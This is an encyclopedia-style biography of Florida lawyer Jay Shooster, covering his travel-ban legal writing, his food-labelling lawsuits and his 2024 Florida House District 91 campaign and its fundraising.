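# Jay Shooster: legal career, 2024 Florida House campaign and AI policy work

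## Legal education and human-rights work

Jay Shooster is an American lawyer from Coral Springs, Florida. He trained in human-rights and national-security law at New York University (NYU), then made his career in consumer protection, suing food companies over misleading marketing. In 2024 he ran for the Florida House of Representatives as a Democrat and lost. During the campaign he also held a fellowship in artificial intelligence (AI) policy at Florida Atlantic University in Boca Raton.

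Most of the dates below come from the entry *Jay Shooster* in Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections. The entry relies partly on a survey Shooster filled in himself.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2012 | Bachelor's degree in philosophy and political science, University of Florida |
| 2016 | Law degree, NYU School of Law |
| January to March 2017 | Articles on the Trump administration for the website Just Security |
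| Before the 2024 campaign | Consumer-protection work against food companies |
| By September 2024 | AI policy fellow, Florida Atlantic University |
| 5 November 2024 | Loses House District 91 to the Republican incumbent, Peggy Gossett-Seidman, by 45.5 to 54.5 percent |

Two terms are relevant to Shooster's later career. AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from AI systems, including systems that people can no longer control. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and argument to look for the ways of doing the most good. Its main causes include global poverty, farmed animals and risks from AI, so it covers both of the more unusual subjects in Shooster's career.

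### Degrees and law-school posts

Shooster's author profile on Just Security lists five posts he held during law school. They were on both sides of the debate over what a government may do in the name of security.

Two of Shooster's internships were in the federal government. One was in the Justice Department's National Security Division, which Congress created in 2006 to put the department's counterterrorism and counter-espionage prosecutors and its intelligence lawyers under one head. The other was in the Terrorism and International Narcotics Unit of the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, the federal prosecutor's office for Manhattan.

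The rest of his student work was in civil and human rights. Through a law-school clinic, where students do legal work under a supervising lawyer, Shooster was placed on the policing policy team of the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund, a civil-rights law organisation. He was a research assistant to Philip Alston, an NYU professor of human-rights law who from 2014 also served as the United Nations' special rapporteur on extreme poverty. He was also a legal intern at the Open Society Justice Initiative, the part of George Soros's Open Society Foundations that brings human-rights cases in national and international courts.

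This list shows where Shooster worked and which specialists he worked for, but not what he contributed. Interns and research assistants mostly write unsigned memos that a supervising lawyer or professor then uses, rewrites or drops. The biographies also do little to corroborate one another. ARZone, an animal-rights podcast on which he appeared as a guest, gave some of the same posts, but podcast guests, like authors, tend to supply their own biographies.

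### The fellowship and Just Security

After graduating, Shooster stayed at NYU as a Masiyiwa-Bernstein Fellow. ARZone placed the fellowship at the law school's Center for Human Rights and Global Justice and described his editorial job as something he did there, so the fellowship seems to have been at least partly a post in legal publishing. The job was associate editor of Just Security, a website on which law professors, former officials and journalists write about national security, civil liberties and human rights. (He also advised animal advocacy organisations on legal strategy.)

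In the week after Donald Trump signed his first order restricting immigration, Just Security listed about thirty new pieces in its digest, with Shooster's at the top. His work on other people's drafts as an associate editor carried no byline, so his signed articles are the best evidence of how he thought as a lawyer at the time.

His author page lists 16 items. Five of them, all from the first three months of 2017, range from news summary to legal argument. None of the five is about AI, and neither are his law-school posts, as described in the profile. The article closest to technology covers a rule about laptops in aircraft cabins, but the dispute was about religious discrimination.

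Two of the five are closer to reporting than to argument. Just Security's *Highlights from Tillerson Hearings on Nat'l Security and Int'l Law Issues* lists 12 moments from the Senate hearing on Rex Tillerson, the former ExxonMobil chief executive whom Trump had chosen as secretary of state. Shooster wrote it with a colleague, Kate Brannen, and it is dated 11 January, the day of the hearing. It is mostly quotation, with a few opinions in asides. When Tillerson agreed that Russia had violated the "international order" in Ukraine, they pointed out that this is not the same thing as international law. They also found it curious that he accepted that Syrian forces had brutally violated the laws of war but balked at the words "war crimes". Because the piece has a joint byline, readers can't tell which of these remarks were Shooster's.

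Just Security's *Comparing* carries his name alone. It appeared on Saturday 28 January, the day after Trump signed the order that became known as the travel ban. Trump had barred nationals of Iran, Iraq, Libya, Somalia, Sudan, Syria and Yemen from entering the country for 90 days, stopped all refugee admissions for 120 days, and stopped refugees from Syria indefinitely. A draft had leaked earlier in the week, and Shooster set the two texts side by side:

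- The entry ban had grown from 30 days to 90.
- A section on safe zones for displaced people inside Syria had gone.
- State and local governments had gained a role in deciding where refugees settle.
- In a sentence about people who would put something else above American law, "religious edicts" had become "violent ideologies".

He said little about the changes. But the last one bears directly on the problem in his more argumentative articles, which is how a court can find religious bias in an order after its drafters have removed some of the religious words.

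### Arguments on the travel ban

Shooster had started working on that problem before Trump signed anything. His Just Security post *What Did the Courts Say When Bush was Accused* appeared in the week after the inauguration, probably on Wednesday 25 January, since his next piece refers to "my post on Wednesday". In it, he examined the most obvious precedent, a registration system called NSEERS that the Bush administration set up after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Under NSEERS, officials singled out immigrants from 24 Muslim-majority countries and North Korea for special interrogation and deportation enforcement. The system had been inactive since 2011, and the Obama administration formally dismantled its rules in December 2016. Shooster thought this would delay a successor only slightly.

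The legal difficulty was the plenary power doctrine, under which American judges defer to the government's immigration rules far more than they would if similar rules applied to citizens. Outside immigration, courts almost always strike down policies that sort people by race, religion or national origin. Scholars disagreed about whether the doctrine protects such discrimination in immigration policy.

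Michael Price and Faiza Patel had written on Lawfare, another national-security law site, that the courts upheld NSEERS but warned that evidence of religious animus would change the result. Shooster checked this against the rulings of the eight federal appeals courts that had decided whether the programme denied immigrants equal protection of the law. All eight had upheld it. Only the Second and Seventh Circuits had given anything like a warning, and both did so in dicta, remarks that do not bind later courts. They drew on *Reno v. American-Arab Anti-Discrimination Committee*, in which the Supreme Court let the government deport people it had targeted for their political association but left room for a rare case of "outrageous" discrimination. The First, Third and Ninth Circuits acknowledged only that such a case might exist, and the Fourth, Fifth and Eleventh did not address the question.

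This is careful work, and its main finding went against the side he favoured. He then claimed that courts were "much more open" to striking down religious discrimination in immigration than many scholars had suggested. That is a strong claim to base on two non-binding remarks, and he conceded in the next sentence that the cases otherwise "don't tell us a whole lot".

The people who challenged NSEERS were undocumented immigrants trying to stop their own deportation, so a win for them would have let a breach of immigration law continue. Shooster thought immigrants in the country lawfully would have a better case, as would anyone who asked a judge only to halt the programme. He also ranked the policies Trump might try. The government would find a ban on entry easiest to defend, a deportation drive harder, and a registry like NSEERS hardest, because people on American soil have more constitutional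 protection than people abroad and judges look more closely at deportation than at exclusion. He admitted that the result could be odd, since the government might lawfully keep Muslims out but be unable to single out undocumented Muslims who had already arrived.

Earlier challengers seem to have offered judges little evidence beyond the list of countries, whereas Trump's opponents had many statements about Muslims from his campaign. Shooster was optimistic that these would persuade "at least some courts". But a critique by Paul Rosenzweig had convinced him that it was not obvious judges would strike down a policy because of what a candidate had said.

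Within a couple of days, while the order was still a draft, he made a different argument in Just Security. In *Trump’s Immigration Policy Risks Violating International Law*, he wrote that the policy could survive review in every American court and still breach treaties that the United States has ratified, chiefly the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and the convention against racial discrimination. He argued that the UN committees that supervise the treaties apply the rule against discrimination even to decisions about who may enter a country, and that they seem to require less proof of discriminatory intent than American judges do. He added that a policy can violate the treaties through its effects alone, unless the government can point to objective and reasonable criteria.

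Shooster's best evidence was the NSEERS programme. Eight American appeals courts had let it stand, but in 2008 the UN Human Rights Committee had called it profiling of Arabs, Muslims and South Asians and urged the United States to end it.

Shooster then argued that a government that helps another to discriminate may break its own obligations, so America's allies might have to stop helping. British intelligence officials, for example, might be unable to share information about an asylum seeker if American officials could use it to work out the person's national origin and refuse entry. He thought allies might even have to penalise companies under their jurisdiction, such as security firms that helped with vetting or airlines that refused to fly Syrians.

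The argument gets weaker as it goes on. Some of the committee findings he cited are tentative: Australia's collection of biometric data from visa applicants in ten countries "may constitute racial profiling", and a Canadian plan for a list of safe countries caused "concern". For the last step, in which allies withhold intelligence, he gave hypothetical examples but no past case. He also wrote that the eight appeals courts had "left the door open" to striking down a more openly discriminatory programme. This was less precise than his own finding from earlier that week, because three of the eight had not mentioned that possibility.

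In *Just Security Posts on Trump's Executive Order on Refugees and Immigration*, Lawfare's editors called Just Security's coverage first-rate and listed three pieces by Shooster: the comparison of drafts, the NSEERS analysis and the article on international law. This is weak praise for him in particular, since Lawfare had asked its colleagues at Just Security to help compile the list.

Two months later, Shooster wrote about a policy that looked similar but reached a mostly opposite conclusion. The Department of Homeland Security had ordered nine airlines to keep laptops and other large electronics out of the cabin on direct flights to the United States from 10 airports, all in Muslim-majority countries. In a Just Security article dated 28 March, *Trump’s Islamophobic Record Provides Backdrop for New Counterterrorism Policies*, he explained why judges might uphold this order even if they kept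 blocking the travel ban.

Judges who ruled against the travel ban had relied on statements tying it to hostility towards Muslims and on the lack of evidence that it served a security purpose. Both points were harder to make about the laptop rule. Nobody had found comparable statements about it, and several people outside the administration thought it responded to a specific threat. Adam Schiff, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, had called the travel ban "arbitrary and discriminatory" but fully supported the laptop rule after a briefing. Lisa Monaco, Barack Obama's former homeland-security adviser, said that in her experience such moves came from specific threat reporting. Britain had brought in a similar rule. Shooster added his fellow contributor Rebecca Hamilton's point that the laptop rule depended on where a passenger had been, while the travel ban depended on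 which passport the passenger held.

Shooster then asked whether an administration with Trump's record could lawfully make any policy that burdens Muslims more than others. A federal judge in Hawaii had written that past conduct need not taint every later effort forever. Shooster answered that Trump might now have to show, to the public if not to judges, that he was not discriminating, and that this burden might be very hard to meet, "and rightfully so". This is more a political judgement than a legal one, and he more or less presented it that way.

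On 26 June 2018, in *Trump v. Hawaii*, the Supreme Court upheld a later version of the travel ban by five votes to four. It considered a First Amendment claim about religion, not the equal-protection ground that Shooster had examined. According to the Brennan Center's *Courts Have Been Hiding Behind National Security for Too Long*, the majority accepted a facially neutral explanation despite striking evidence of religious bias, and deferred to the president on entry and national security. The ruling fits Shooster's warnings that a ban on entry would be the easiest policy to defend and that campaign statements might not be enough. He had hoped judges would rely on such statements, but only some lower-court judges did. Truthout's *In Upholding Muslim Ban, the Supreme Court Ignored International Law* complained that all nine justices had disregarded the treaties, which fits Shooster's view that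 international law goes further than American judges will. His article on that subject, however, predicted what allied governments would do, which the ruling does not test.

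## Lawsuits against food companies

Shooster came to animal law through his consulting for advocacy organisations. By April 2019 he was "of counsel" (neither a partner nor an ordinary associate) to Richman Law Group, a New York firm that brings consumer-protection and civil-rights cases. That month he talked with students at Harvard Law School about his work. In *Coffee Chat with Jay Shooster* (2019), the Harvard Animal Law & Policy Program described his field as animal welfare litigation and his allies as advocates for animals, workers' rights, food justice and the environment. An effective altruism group co-sponsored the event.

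He later became an associate and the firm's Senior Animal Welfare Legal Fellow. According to the Animal Law Podcast, which interviewed him more than once, the companies he had opposed on behalf of nonprofits and consumers included Tyson Foods, Kraft Heinz and Unilever. His consumer cases depended mostly on what shoppers understood.

### How a deceptive-marketing suit works

American regulators leave many of the words on food packaging undefined. The Department of Agriculture, for example, does not define "humanely raised". In *Animal Welfare Consumer Protection Litigation*, Thaemert (2023) reported that the department and its food-safety agency had received at least six petitions about such labels in ten years and acted on none. Tyson also failed in 2011 to persuade the department to regulate a "humanely raised" label on a rival's chicken. Officials replied that shoppers could look up the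 meaning on the rival's website.

Advocates have therefore sued food companies over how they describe their products. They start with a specific claim on a label, menu or website. The claim has to be material, meaning it is likely to affect what a reasonable consumer buys. The lawyers then look for evidence that the company's practice doesn't match the claim. In animal cases, this evidence often comes from undercover investigators, but it can also come from laboratory tests, government records and the decisions of certification bodies.

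The judge then has to consider what a reasonable consumer would take the claim to mean. The claim must be likely to mislead a significant share of reasonable shoppers. Lawyers often use surveys to support their reading. In *Phan v. Sargento Foods, Inc* (2021), the US District Court for the Northern District of California said that plaintiffs in California need not prove that the company meant to deceive anyone, whereas in Alabama a company has a defence if it did not act knowingly.

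Who may sue depends on the state. According to Thaemert, only a consumer who has suffered harm can sue in California. That consumer can bring a class action, a suit on behalf of everyone who bought the same product.

The District of Columbia is much more open to these lawsuits. Its Consumer Protection Procedures Act lets public-interest organisations sue without having suffered an injury of their own, which federal courts require. Judge Deahl adopted this reading for the D.C. Court of Appeals in *ALDF v. Hormel Corp* (2021), a dispute over Hormel's "Natural Choice" meat advertising. Inside Class Actions' *A closer look* (2022) predicted that more suits would follow.

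Much of the dispute takes place long before a trial, when the company asks the judge to dismiss the case. The judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether they make a plausible case. If they do, the case continues, but the judge has not found that anyone lied.

A successful plaintiff can get damages, legal fees and an injunction, which is an order to stop making the claim. Nonprofits in the District sometimes seek no damages. Companies may also settle by agreeing to change a label. Results have been mixed. PETA brought the first such suit over farmed animals in 2002, against the California Milk Advisory Board's "Happy Cows" advertisements, and lost because the law did not apply to a quasi-governmental body. Ten years later, the Animal Legal Defense Fund sued an egg producer over a picture of a hen outdoors. The producer agreed to remove the misleading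 labels, obtain a welfare certification and donate to animal causes.

Thaemert is sympathetic to these suits but thinks their main limitation is that they address what companies say about animals, not how they treat them. A company can usually comply by changing its packaging without changing conditions on the farm.

### Animal Outlook v. Cooke Aquaculture

Cooke Aquaculture is a Canadian company that sells farmed salmon under the True North brand. In 2019 an investigator for the advocacy group Animal Outlook took a job at its hatchery in Bingham, Maine, and made what SalmonBusiness called a covert video recording. Writing as "Sam" in *We're taking on Cooke Aquaculture over sustainability claims*, the investigator described overcrowded, filthy tanks and workers who abused the fish. Maine authorities declined to bring criminal charges, although, according to Sam, law enforcement had concluded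 that workers at the site were learning bad methods of handling and killing fish.

Animal Outlook, represented by the law firm Richman, also sued Cooke under consumer law in D.C. Superior Court. It argued that Cooke misled shoppers by describing its salmon as "naturally raised" and "ecologically sound" and claiming "optimal" standards of animal welfare. The group announced the suit on 30 June 2020 in jenny's blog post *Animal Outlook Sues Salmon Factory Farm* (2020), although the trade press later dated the complaint to January. Sam also pointed to Cooke's regulatory record, including the escape of 250,000 non-native salmon in Washington State and permit violations in Maine. The footage mainly concerns the welfare claim, but this record is relevant to whether the salmon was "ecologically sound".

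The choice of court was important because D.C. law didn't require Animal Outlook to present itself as a disappointed buyer of salmon, which would have been implausible for a group that campaigns for veganism.

Judge Heidi Pasichow refused to dismiss the case in mid-2021, IntraFish reported in *Cooke unable to quash lawsuit over 'deceptive marketing practices'* (2021). She dismissed it the following April, holding that her court lacked personal jurisdiction, which is authority over a defendant based on its ties to a place, according to SeafoodSource's *Sustainability lawsuit against Cooke dismissed, animal welfare group exploring legal options* (2022). Animal Outlook had shown her only one sale of the farmed salmon in the District, which accounted for $19.99 of a $39.99 order. The order was from a range that carried Martha Stewart's name, according to IntraFish's *Judge dismisses deceptive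 farmed salmon marketing lawsuit against Cooke* (2022).

So the District's generous rule for nonprofits was of limited use. Animal Outlook could sue without an injury of its own, but only if Cooke had a substantial connection to the city.

Pasichow closed the case without testing the allegations, so she did not find that Cooke's marketing was accurate. She called the alleged conditions, which included hungry fish eating the eyes of live ones, "grotesque and reprehensible." Shooster correctly told SeafoodSource that the court had decided nothing about the practices Animal Outlook had uncovered. He was less precise about the reason, saying the judge had found that Cooke was not making its claims directly to District consumers, whereas the passage SeafoodSource quoted from her order is about the lack of sales.

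Cooke welcomed the dismissal. Its spokesman, Joel Richardson, called fish farming one of the most environmentally sustainable ways to produce protein and pointed to True North products' certifications. He also cited a January 2022 ruling in which the Washington State Supreme Court upheld a permit for Cooke to farm steelhead trout in Puget Sound. The permit case had no real bearing on the Maine hatchery or on what shoppers understood by "optimal".

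Several people share the credit for this case. The investigator obtained the footage, Piper Hoffman directed legal advocacy at Animal Outlook, and Shooster was one of the outside lawyers. He explained the suit on the podcast with Hoffman and spoke for the firm after the dismissal, but it is less clear how much of the drafting and argument was his.

### Three class actions

Shooster also worked on three federal class actions. The filing dates below come from Law360's list of his cases, *Jay R. Shooster*.

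| Case | Federal court | Filed | Disputed claim | Last recorded position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phan v. Sargento Foods | Northern District of California | 21 December 2020 | "No Antibiotics" on cheese | Part of the case allowed to continue, June 2021 |
| Starr v. Mowi | Maine | 31 December 2020 | "Sustainably sourced" on smoked salmon | Pending |
| Marshall v. Red Lobster | Central District of California | 11 June 2021 | "Sustainable" on menus | Dismissed, May 2025 |

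**Sargento.** Quynh Phan, a Californian, bought Sargento cheese with "No Antibiotics*" on the packet. The asterisk led to a small-print note that the milk did not contain antibiotics. Phan's lawyers argued that shoppers would take the large print to mean that the cows had never received any. *Class Action Complaint* (Mak and Richman, 2020) cited a Consumer Reports survey in which 67 percent of consumers read such a claim that way. It also stated that a laboratory had found the antibiotic sulfamethazine in one of Sargento's cheddars.

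Sargento replied that its small print was perfectly clear and that shoppers already identify dairy products from never-treated cows by the word "organic". The cheddar contained 0.985 parts per billion of sulfamethazine. In FoodNavigator-USA's *Sargento 'No Antibiotics' lawsuit to proceed* (2021), the company compared this to less than half a teaspoon of water in an Olympic swimming pool. The same article noted, however, that American rules prohibit the drug in lactating dairy cattle and that regulators recognise no acceptable level of residue.

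On 2 June 2021, Judge Edward Chen allowed part of the case to go forward. He thought a reasonable shopper might assume that antibiotics given to a cow end up in its milk, even if science shows otherwise, and so might read the small print as a statement about the cow. He dismissed the allegation that the cheese itself contained antibiotics, because Phan had not bought the cheddar that the laboratory tested and one test of one product was weak evidence about the rest of the range, but he let Phan amend it. He also struck out the nationwide claims and allowed Phan to represent only Californian buyers.

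Shooster told FoodNavigator-USA that the substance of the decision was "a major victory for consumers" and "the beginning of the end" for such deceptive labels. That was an overstatement, because the court ruled only that the label might be misleading. *Sargento Cheeses*, an entry in the watchdog Truth in Advertising's list of class actions, records no result. Mak and Richman head the complaint, so Shooster's clearest contribution to the case is as its spokesman. In January 2021, the nonprofit Beyond Pesticides filed a separate suit in D.C. over the same label, as Daily Intake reported in *Sargento Foods Faces Two Labeling Suits Regarding No Antibiotics Claims on Cheeses* (2021).

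**Mowi.** Abigail Starr sued over smoked salmon sold under Ducktrap River of Maine, a brand of Mowi, the world's largest salmon farmer. She alleged that the fish came from industrial farms that used unsustainable methods. Henn (2021) reported that Starr had written to the company before suing and that it had declined to offer her compensation. Henn listed Shooster as one of Starr's four lawyers. Truth in Advertising's *Ducktrap River of Maine Smoked Salmon Products* lists the case as pending, but this may be out of date.

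In November 2020, before Starr filed, other buyers brought a class action in New York, Neversink General Store v. Mowi. Daily Intake reported in *Proposed Settlement in Mowi Smoked Salmon Class Action* (2021) that they alleged the salmon was neither sustainable nor natural and did not come from Maine. Mowi agreed to set up a $1.3 million fund and pay buyers $2.50 per product. It also agreed to stop using "sustainably sourced", "all natural" and "Naturally Smoked Salmon FROM MAINE" on Ducktrap products for two years, according to PerishableNews' *Proposed Settlement in Mowi Smoked Salmon Class Action*. The court gave the settlement final approval in November 2021, according to Truth in Advertising.

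**Red Lobster.** Shooster's role is clearest in this case because he and Matthew Strugar are the two lawyers named on the complaint. Their client, Dezzi Rae Marshall, had ordered dishes such as the "Ultimate Feast" from a menu that carried the words "Traceable. Sustainable. Responsible." and a promise that all the seafood was "sourced to the highest standards". In *Marshall v. Red Lobster complaint*, Strugar and Shooster (2021) argued that diners would take this language to cover both the environment and animal welfare.

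Their evidence on lobster was fairly specific. In April 2020 a federal court ruled that officials had broken the Endangered Species Act by regulating lobster fishing in the Gulf of Maine too loosely. It found the fishery could harm North Atlantic right whales at more than three times the sustainable rate. That August the Marine Stewardship Council, which certifies fisheries, suspended its approval. On shrimp, Strugar and Shooster relied on general conditions in Indonesia, Vietnam, India and China, where Red Lobster bought its shrimp. They described overcrowded ponds, heavy use of antibiotics, and eyestalk ablation, in which farmers crush, burn or cut off a gland in the female's eyestalk to make her breed more.

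Red Lobster's lawyers, Lukitsch and Ahmadian (2022), objected in *Reply in Support Defendants' Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's First Amended Complaint* that Marshall had not connected the chain to any particular shrimp farm and that one of her consumer studies had surveyed European grocery shoppers. They argued that the menu promised nothing about animal welfare and invited diners to read more on a website, much as officials had once told Tyson that shoppers could do. They also pointed out that Marshall had eaten at the restaurant on 4 January 2020, before the court ruling and the suspension.

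The point about dates was a good one if Marshall had to prove what Red Lobster knew when it served her. It is weaker evidence that the lobster was sustainable, because the fishing methods predated the findings about them. The objection about shrimp farms seems harder to answer, at least on the evidence in the complaint.

Judge John Kronstadt let the case continue anyway, as Undercurrent News reported in *US federal judge allows lawsuit against Red Lobster over sustainability claims* (2024). A different Richman fellow, Brooke Dekolf, spoke for the firm in SeafoodSource's *Judge denies Red Lobster's motion to dismiss class action sustainability suit*. Red Lobster filed for bankruptcy later in 2024. On 27 May 2025 Kronstadt permanently dismissed the suit, before anyone had proved or disproved that the menu was deceptive. He did so because a bankruptcy order had released the company from claims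 of this type, according to Bloomberg Law's *Red Lobster Beats Consumer's False-Ad Suit Post-Bankruptcy Order* (2025).

### Marketing claims that companies dropped

Shooster's 2024 campaign said that his legal work had led to the removal of misleading marketing claims. Of the four companies above, only Mowi is known to have dropped any marketing wording, and Top Class Actions' *Mowi USA Ducktrap salmon $1.3M class action settlement* lists lawyers from two other firms as counsel for the buyers. Richman may still have added to the pressure on Mowi, because it had sued the company over the same brand on behalf of a nonprofit three months before the Neversink case (Organic Consumers Association, 2020). IntraFish reported that the nonprofit sought only Mowi's compliance with D.C. consumer law, not money.

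A suit against the supermarket chain ALDI fits the campaign's statement better. Richman represented another nonprofit, Toxin Free USA, which objected to the slogan "Simple. Sustainable. Seafood." on fresh Atlantic salmon. The group filed in D.C. Superior Court in May 2021 and asked for no damages. Pasichow, the judge in the Cooke case, refused to dismiss the complaint (Toxin Free USA, 2022), and the parties settled two years later. According to PR Newswire (2024), ALDI agreed to remove "Sustainable" from the salmon's labels and online marketing and to begin moving some of its supply to certified farms. The second promise goes beyond packaging, which is unexpected given Thaemert's main criticism of these suits.

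ALDI denied that the word had misled anyone, and the settlement left the question undecided. Shooster was at Richman in the month after the firm's client filed, and in 2022 he cited Pasichow's ruling to SeafoodSource as a sign that courts would not tolerate deceptive claims about seafood. This shows that he followed the case closely, but not that he worked on it. The campaign's statement is therefore well supported for his firm and plausible for him. His work against Tyson, Kraft Heinz and Unilever may include stronger examples.

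## The 2024 campaign for House District 91

Florida's House District 91 covers Boca Raton, Highland Beach and part of West Boca, in southern Palm Beach County. In June 2023 Shooster filed to challenge Peggy Gossett-Seidman, the Republican who had won the seat seven months earlier. It was his first run for office. He raised more than three times as much money as she did but lost by nine points.

### The seat and the incumbent

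Democrats had long held this part of the county. Redistricting in 2022 added more conservative coastal neighbourhoods, according to Pollack (2024) in the Coastal Star, a local newspaper. Florida Politics' *Two Republicans battle it out in left-leaning Palm Beach House district* reported that voters in the new district had backed Joe Biden by 4.5 points in 2020. In 2022, however, they backed the Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, by about 9 points. By the autumn of 2024, 35 percent of the district's registered voters were Republicans and 32 percent were Democrats.

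Gossett-Seidman, a former sportswriter and Highland Beach town commissioner, won the seat on the day of DeSantis's victory. She beat Andy Thomson, a Democrat and Boca Raton council member, by 38,984 votes to 36,361, or 52 to 48 percent, according to Ballotpedia's *Andy Thomson*. Thomson had raised $424,297 to her $112,495, although she also lent her campaign $200,000. He also had more high-profile endorsements (Geggis, 2022, *Outraised and outspent, Peggy Gossett-Seidman flips district red anyway*). Shooster would have the same two advantages in 2024, but they had not been enough for Thomson, who had a record in local office.

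Gossett-Seidman was hard to portray as an extremist on abortion because she had voted in April 2023 against Florida's ban on abortion after six weeks of pregnancy. Choice Tracker, a website that follows legislators' positions on abortion, quotes her saying the vote "stands for itself". But she had spoken in favour of the previous 15-week limit, which had no exceptions for rape or incest. She also voted to let people carry concealed guns without a permit.

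Gossett-Seidman could also point to eight bills she had passed in her first two years, according to Florida Politics' *Peggy Gossett-Seidman aims to fend off better-funded challenger Jay Shooster* (2024). One unsealed grand jury testimony in the Jeffrey Epstein case and drew national attention. Another protected voters from accidental changes to their registration when they renewed a driver's licence. DeSantis vetoed her bill on reporting contaminated water. She also secured state money for local projects. Florida Politics put the total at $12.3 million for the district, while Pollack put it at $10.3 million for Boca Raton and Highland Beach. The two figures may cover different areas.

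### Nomination and endorsements

Shooster's opening message focused more on the state government than on his opponent. "Tallahassee has become too extreme for the people it represents," he told Florida Politics, listing women's rights, public education, property insurance, the environment and guns. His announcement described his consumer and animal-welfare cases, his teaching at Brooklyn Law School and his volunteering for the gun-control group Moms Demand Action, and mentioned that he had donated a kidney to a stranger.

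Elected Democrats backed Shooster early. By 20 June 2023, Congressman Jared Moskowitz, two state senators and two state representatives had endorsed him (Geggis, 2023, *5 elected Democrats throw their weight behind lawyer's state House bid*). Congresswoman Lois Frankel had joined them by April 2024 (Florida Politics, 2024, *Overwhelming support Jay Shooster campaign reports crossing 500K for HD 91 bid*).

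He had one possible rival for the nomination, Michaelangelo Hamilton, a Boca Raton insurance agent. Florida Politics' *Jay Shooster enters 2024 with 378K war chest for HD 91 bid* (2024) noted that Hamilton had run for Congress in 2022 at age 22, three years below the minimum age to serve. Hamilton put $200 into his campaign account and had not qualified for the ballot a day before the deadline. Shooster and Gossett-Seidman both won their parties' nominations unopposed, so neither had to spend money on a primary.

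Boca Raton council members Yvette Drucker and Thomson, the losing candidate in 2022, backed Shooster in late August, Florida Politics reported. His other supporters included the service workers' union SEIU Florida, the county teachers' union, Florida Planned Parenthood's political committee and Equality Florida Action, which campaigns for LGBTQ rights.

Several police and firefighter unions, however, backed Gossett-Seidman, as did chambers of commerce and other business groups. The South Florida Sun-Sentinel endorsed Shooster, and the Palm Beach Post endorsed Gossett-Seidman, its former employee. Shooster's endorsements show that Democrats and their usual allies wanted the seat back, but include little sign of support from Republicans. He needed Republican support more than Thomson had, because voter registration had shifted further against Democrats since 2022.

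### Platform

Shooster set out three main issues in his survey for Ballotpedia.

**Abortion.** He said that women and their doctors should make decisions about abortion and pregnancy, and promised to stop politicians from interfering. His attacks on Gossett-Seidman focused on her support for the 15-week limit. They disagreed on abortion, but less than he and most Republicans would have, since she had voted against the stricter law then in force.

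**Property insurance.** Shooster accused the legislature of giving insurers a "billion-dollar-bailout" and making it easier for them to deny valid claims, while Floridians paid the highest rates in the country. He wanted a seat on the House subcommittee for insurance and banking, and cited his cases against food companies as evidence that he would stand up to insurers. He was less specific about the remedy than about the problem. Florida Politics reported that he wanted the state to "get creative" in attracting insurers back.

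To reduce gun violence, Shooster supported background checks for gun purchases, firearm safety courses and a ban on assault weapons, and opposed lowering the minimum age for buying guns. He also wanted more money for policing, mental health counselling, affordable housing and job training. In advertisements, he attacked his opponent's vote for permitless carry. She replied that the old permit rule had inconvenienced only law-abiding citizens.

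His platform gave less prominence to LGBTQ protections, access to voting, the environment, and state investment in artificial intelligence and "alternative proteins", which replace meat and other animal products. The alternative proteins proposal is the clearest link between his platform and his work in animal law.

### How the money moved

A Florida House candidate's campaign account may accept no more than $1,000 from each donor per election. A political committee supporting the candidate may accept much larger donations, which is how a nurse practitioner in Brooklyn could give $20,000 in support of Shooster. His main committee, Future Leaders Florida, began taking donations in April 2023, two months before he filed, according to Florida Politics' *Jay Shooster says he's raised nearly $300K in bid for Palm Beach*. He opened another committee, New Future Leaders Florida, in late August 2024.

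The totals below combine each candidate's campaign account and committees. The last row comes from Pollack and the others from Florida Politics. Some of Shooster's totals include $25,000 that he lent his campaign.

| Date | Shooster raised | Shooster had left | Gossett-Seidman raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early July 2023 | Nearly $300,000 | – | $11,500 |
| 30 September 2023 | $370,000 | $350,000 | $27,500 |
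| 31 December 2023 | About $410,000 | $378,000 | $52,000 |
| 31 March 2024 | $516,000 | – | – |
| Late August 2024 | $676,000 | $567,000 | $140,000 |
| 4 October 2024 | More than $800,000 | $269,000 | $226,500 |
| 29 October 2024 | $895,000 | $48,000 | Nearly $250,000 |
| After the election | Almost $1.1 million | – | $338,000 |

The early gap is a little misleading because sitting legislators cannot raise money during the legislative session, and the 2023 session had ended only in May. In October 2023, Gossett-Seidman told Florida Politics that money was "not my focus right now".

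Shooster saved most of his money for the autumn. Florida Politics reported that he spent $378,000 between 7 September and 4 October 2024. The largest part, $175,000, went to the Florida House Democratic Campaign Committee, the party's fund for state House races. He also paid Impact Politics, a California firm, $166,000 for advertising, and spent $20,000 on digital services and $6,000 on signs.

So almost half of that month's spending went to a committee that Shooster did not control. Some of it may have come back to him as advertising. *Political Files*, in the Federal Communications Commission's public archive of broadcasters' records, lists documents from the House Democrats' committee that a station uploaded in late October. One names both Shooster and Tom Keen, a Democratic representative defending a seat elsewhere in Florida. The list gives no prices, so it is unclear how much the committee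 spent on either man, or whether Shooster got back as much as he had given.

### Reconciling the totals

Ballotpedia gives much lower figures for Shooster, with $580,932 in contributions and $549,663 in spending. It probably counted only his campaign account, and it warns that its data may be incomplete and may not include all spending on a candidate's behalf. The figures can't be an old total for all his accounts, which had together spent only about $109,000 by late August.

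State filings republished by the website Transparency USA support this reading. The site lists the candidate and his committees separately. It shows $170,167 in contributions to the campaign account alone up to March 2024, when his campaign announced $516,000 overall. Adding his $25,000 loan gives the $195,000 that the campaign reported for that account. The account would have had to almost double after late August to reach Ballotpedia's figure, but that is plausible for the last ten weeks of a race.

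Future Leaders Florida took in $389,198 and paid out $380,888, according to Transparency USA's *Future Leaders Florida*. Its two largest payments were $150,000 to New Future Leaders Florida and $100,000 to the House Democrats' committee, so the other $75,000 that Shooster gave the House Democrats seems to have come from his campaign account or the newer committee.

The campaign account and Future Leaders Florida together received $970,130, so Florida Politics could report more than $800,000 in early October without contradicting Ballotpedia. That sum is still about $130,000 less than Pollack's total. New Future Leaders Florida may have raised the difference from its own donors, or Pollack may have counted some money twice, once when donors gave it to the first committee and again when that committee transferred it to the second. A precise total would require the second committee's filings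 and would have to exclude transfers between the accounts.

### Where the donors lived

Soon after Shooster entered the race, The Capitolist, a Florida political news site, criticised his fundraising in *Upstart Jay Shooster's HD91 campaign largely underwritten by out-of-state tech, healthcare dollars*. It reported that only six of the first 49 donations to Future Leaders Florida came from Florida, and that four of the six donors shared his surname. Shooster did not respond to its requests for comment.

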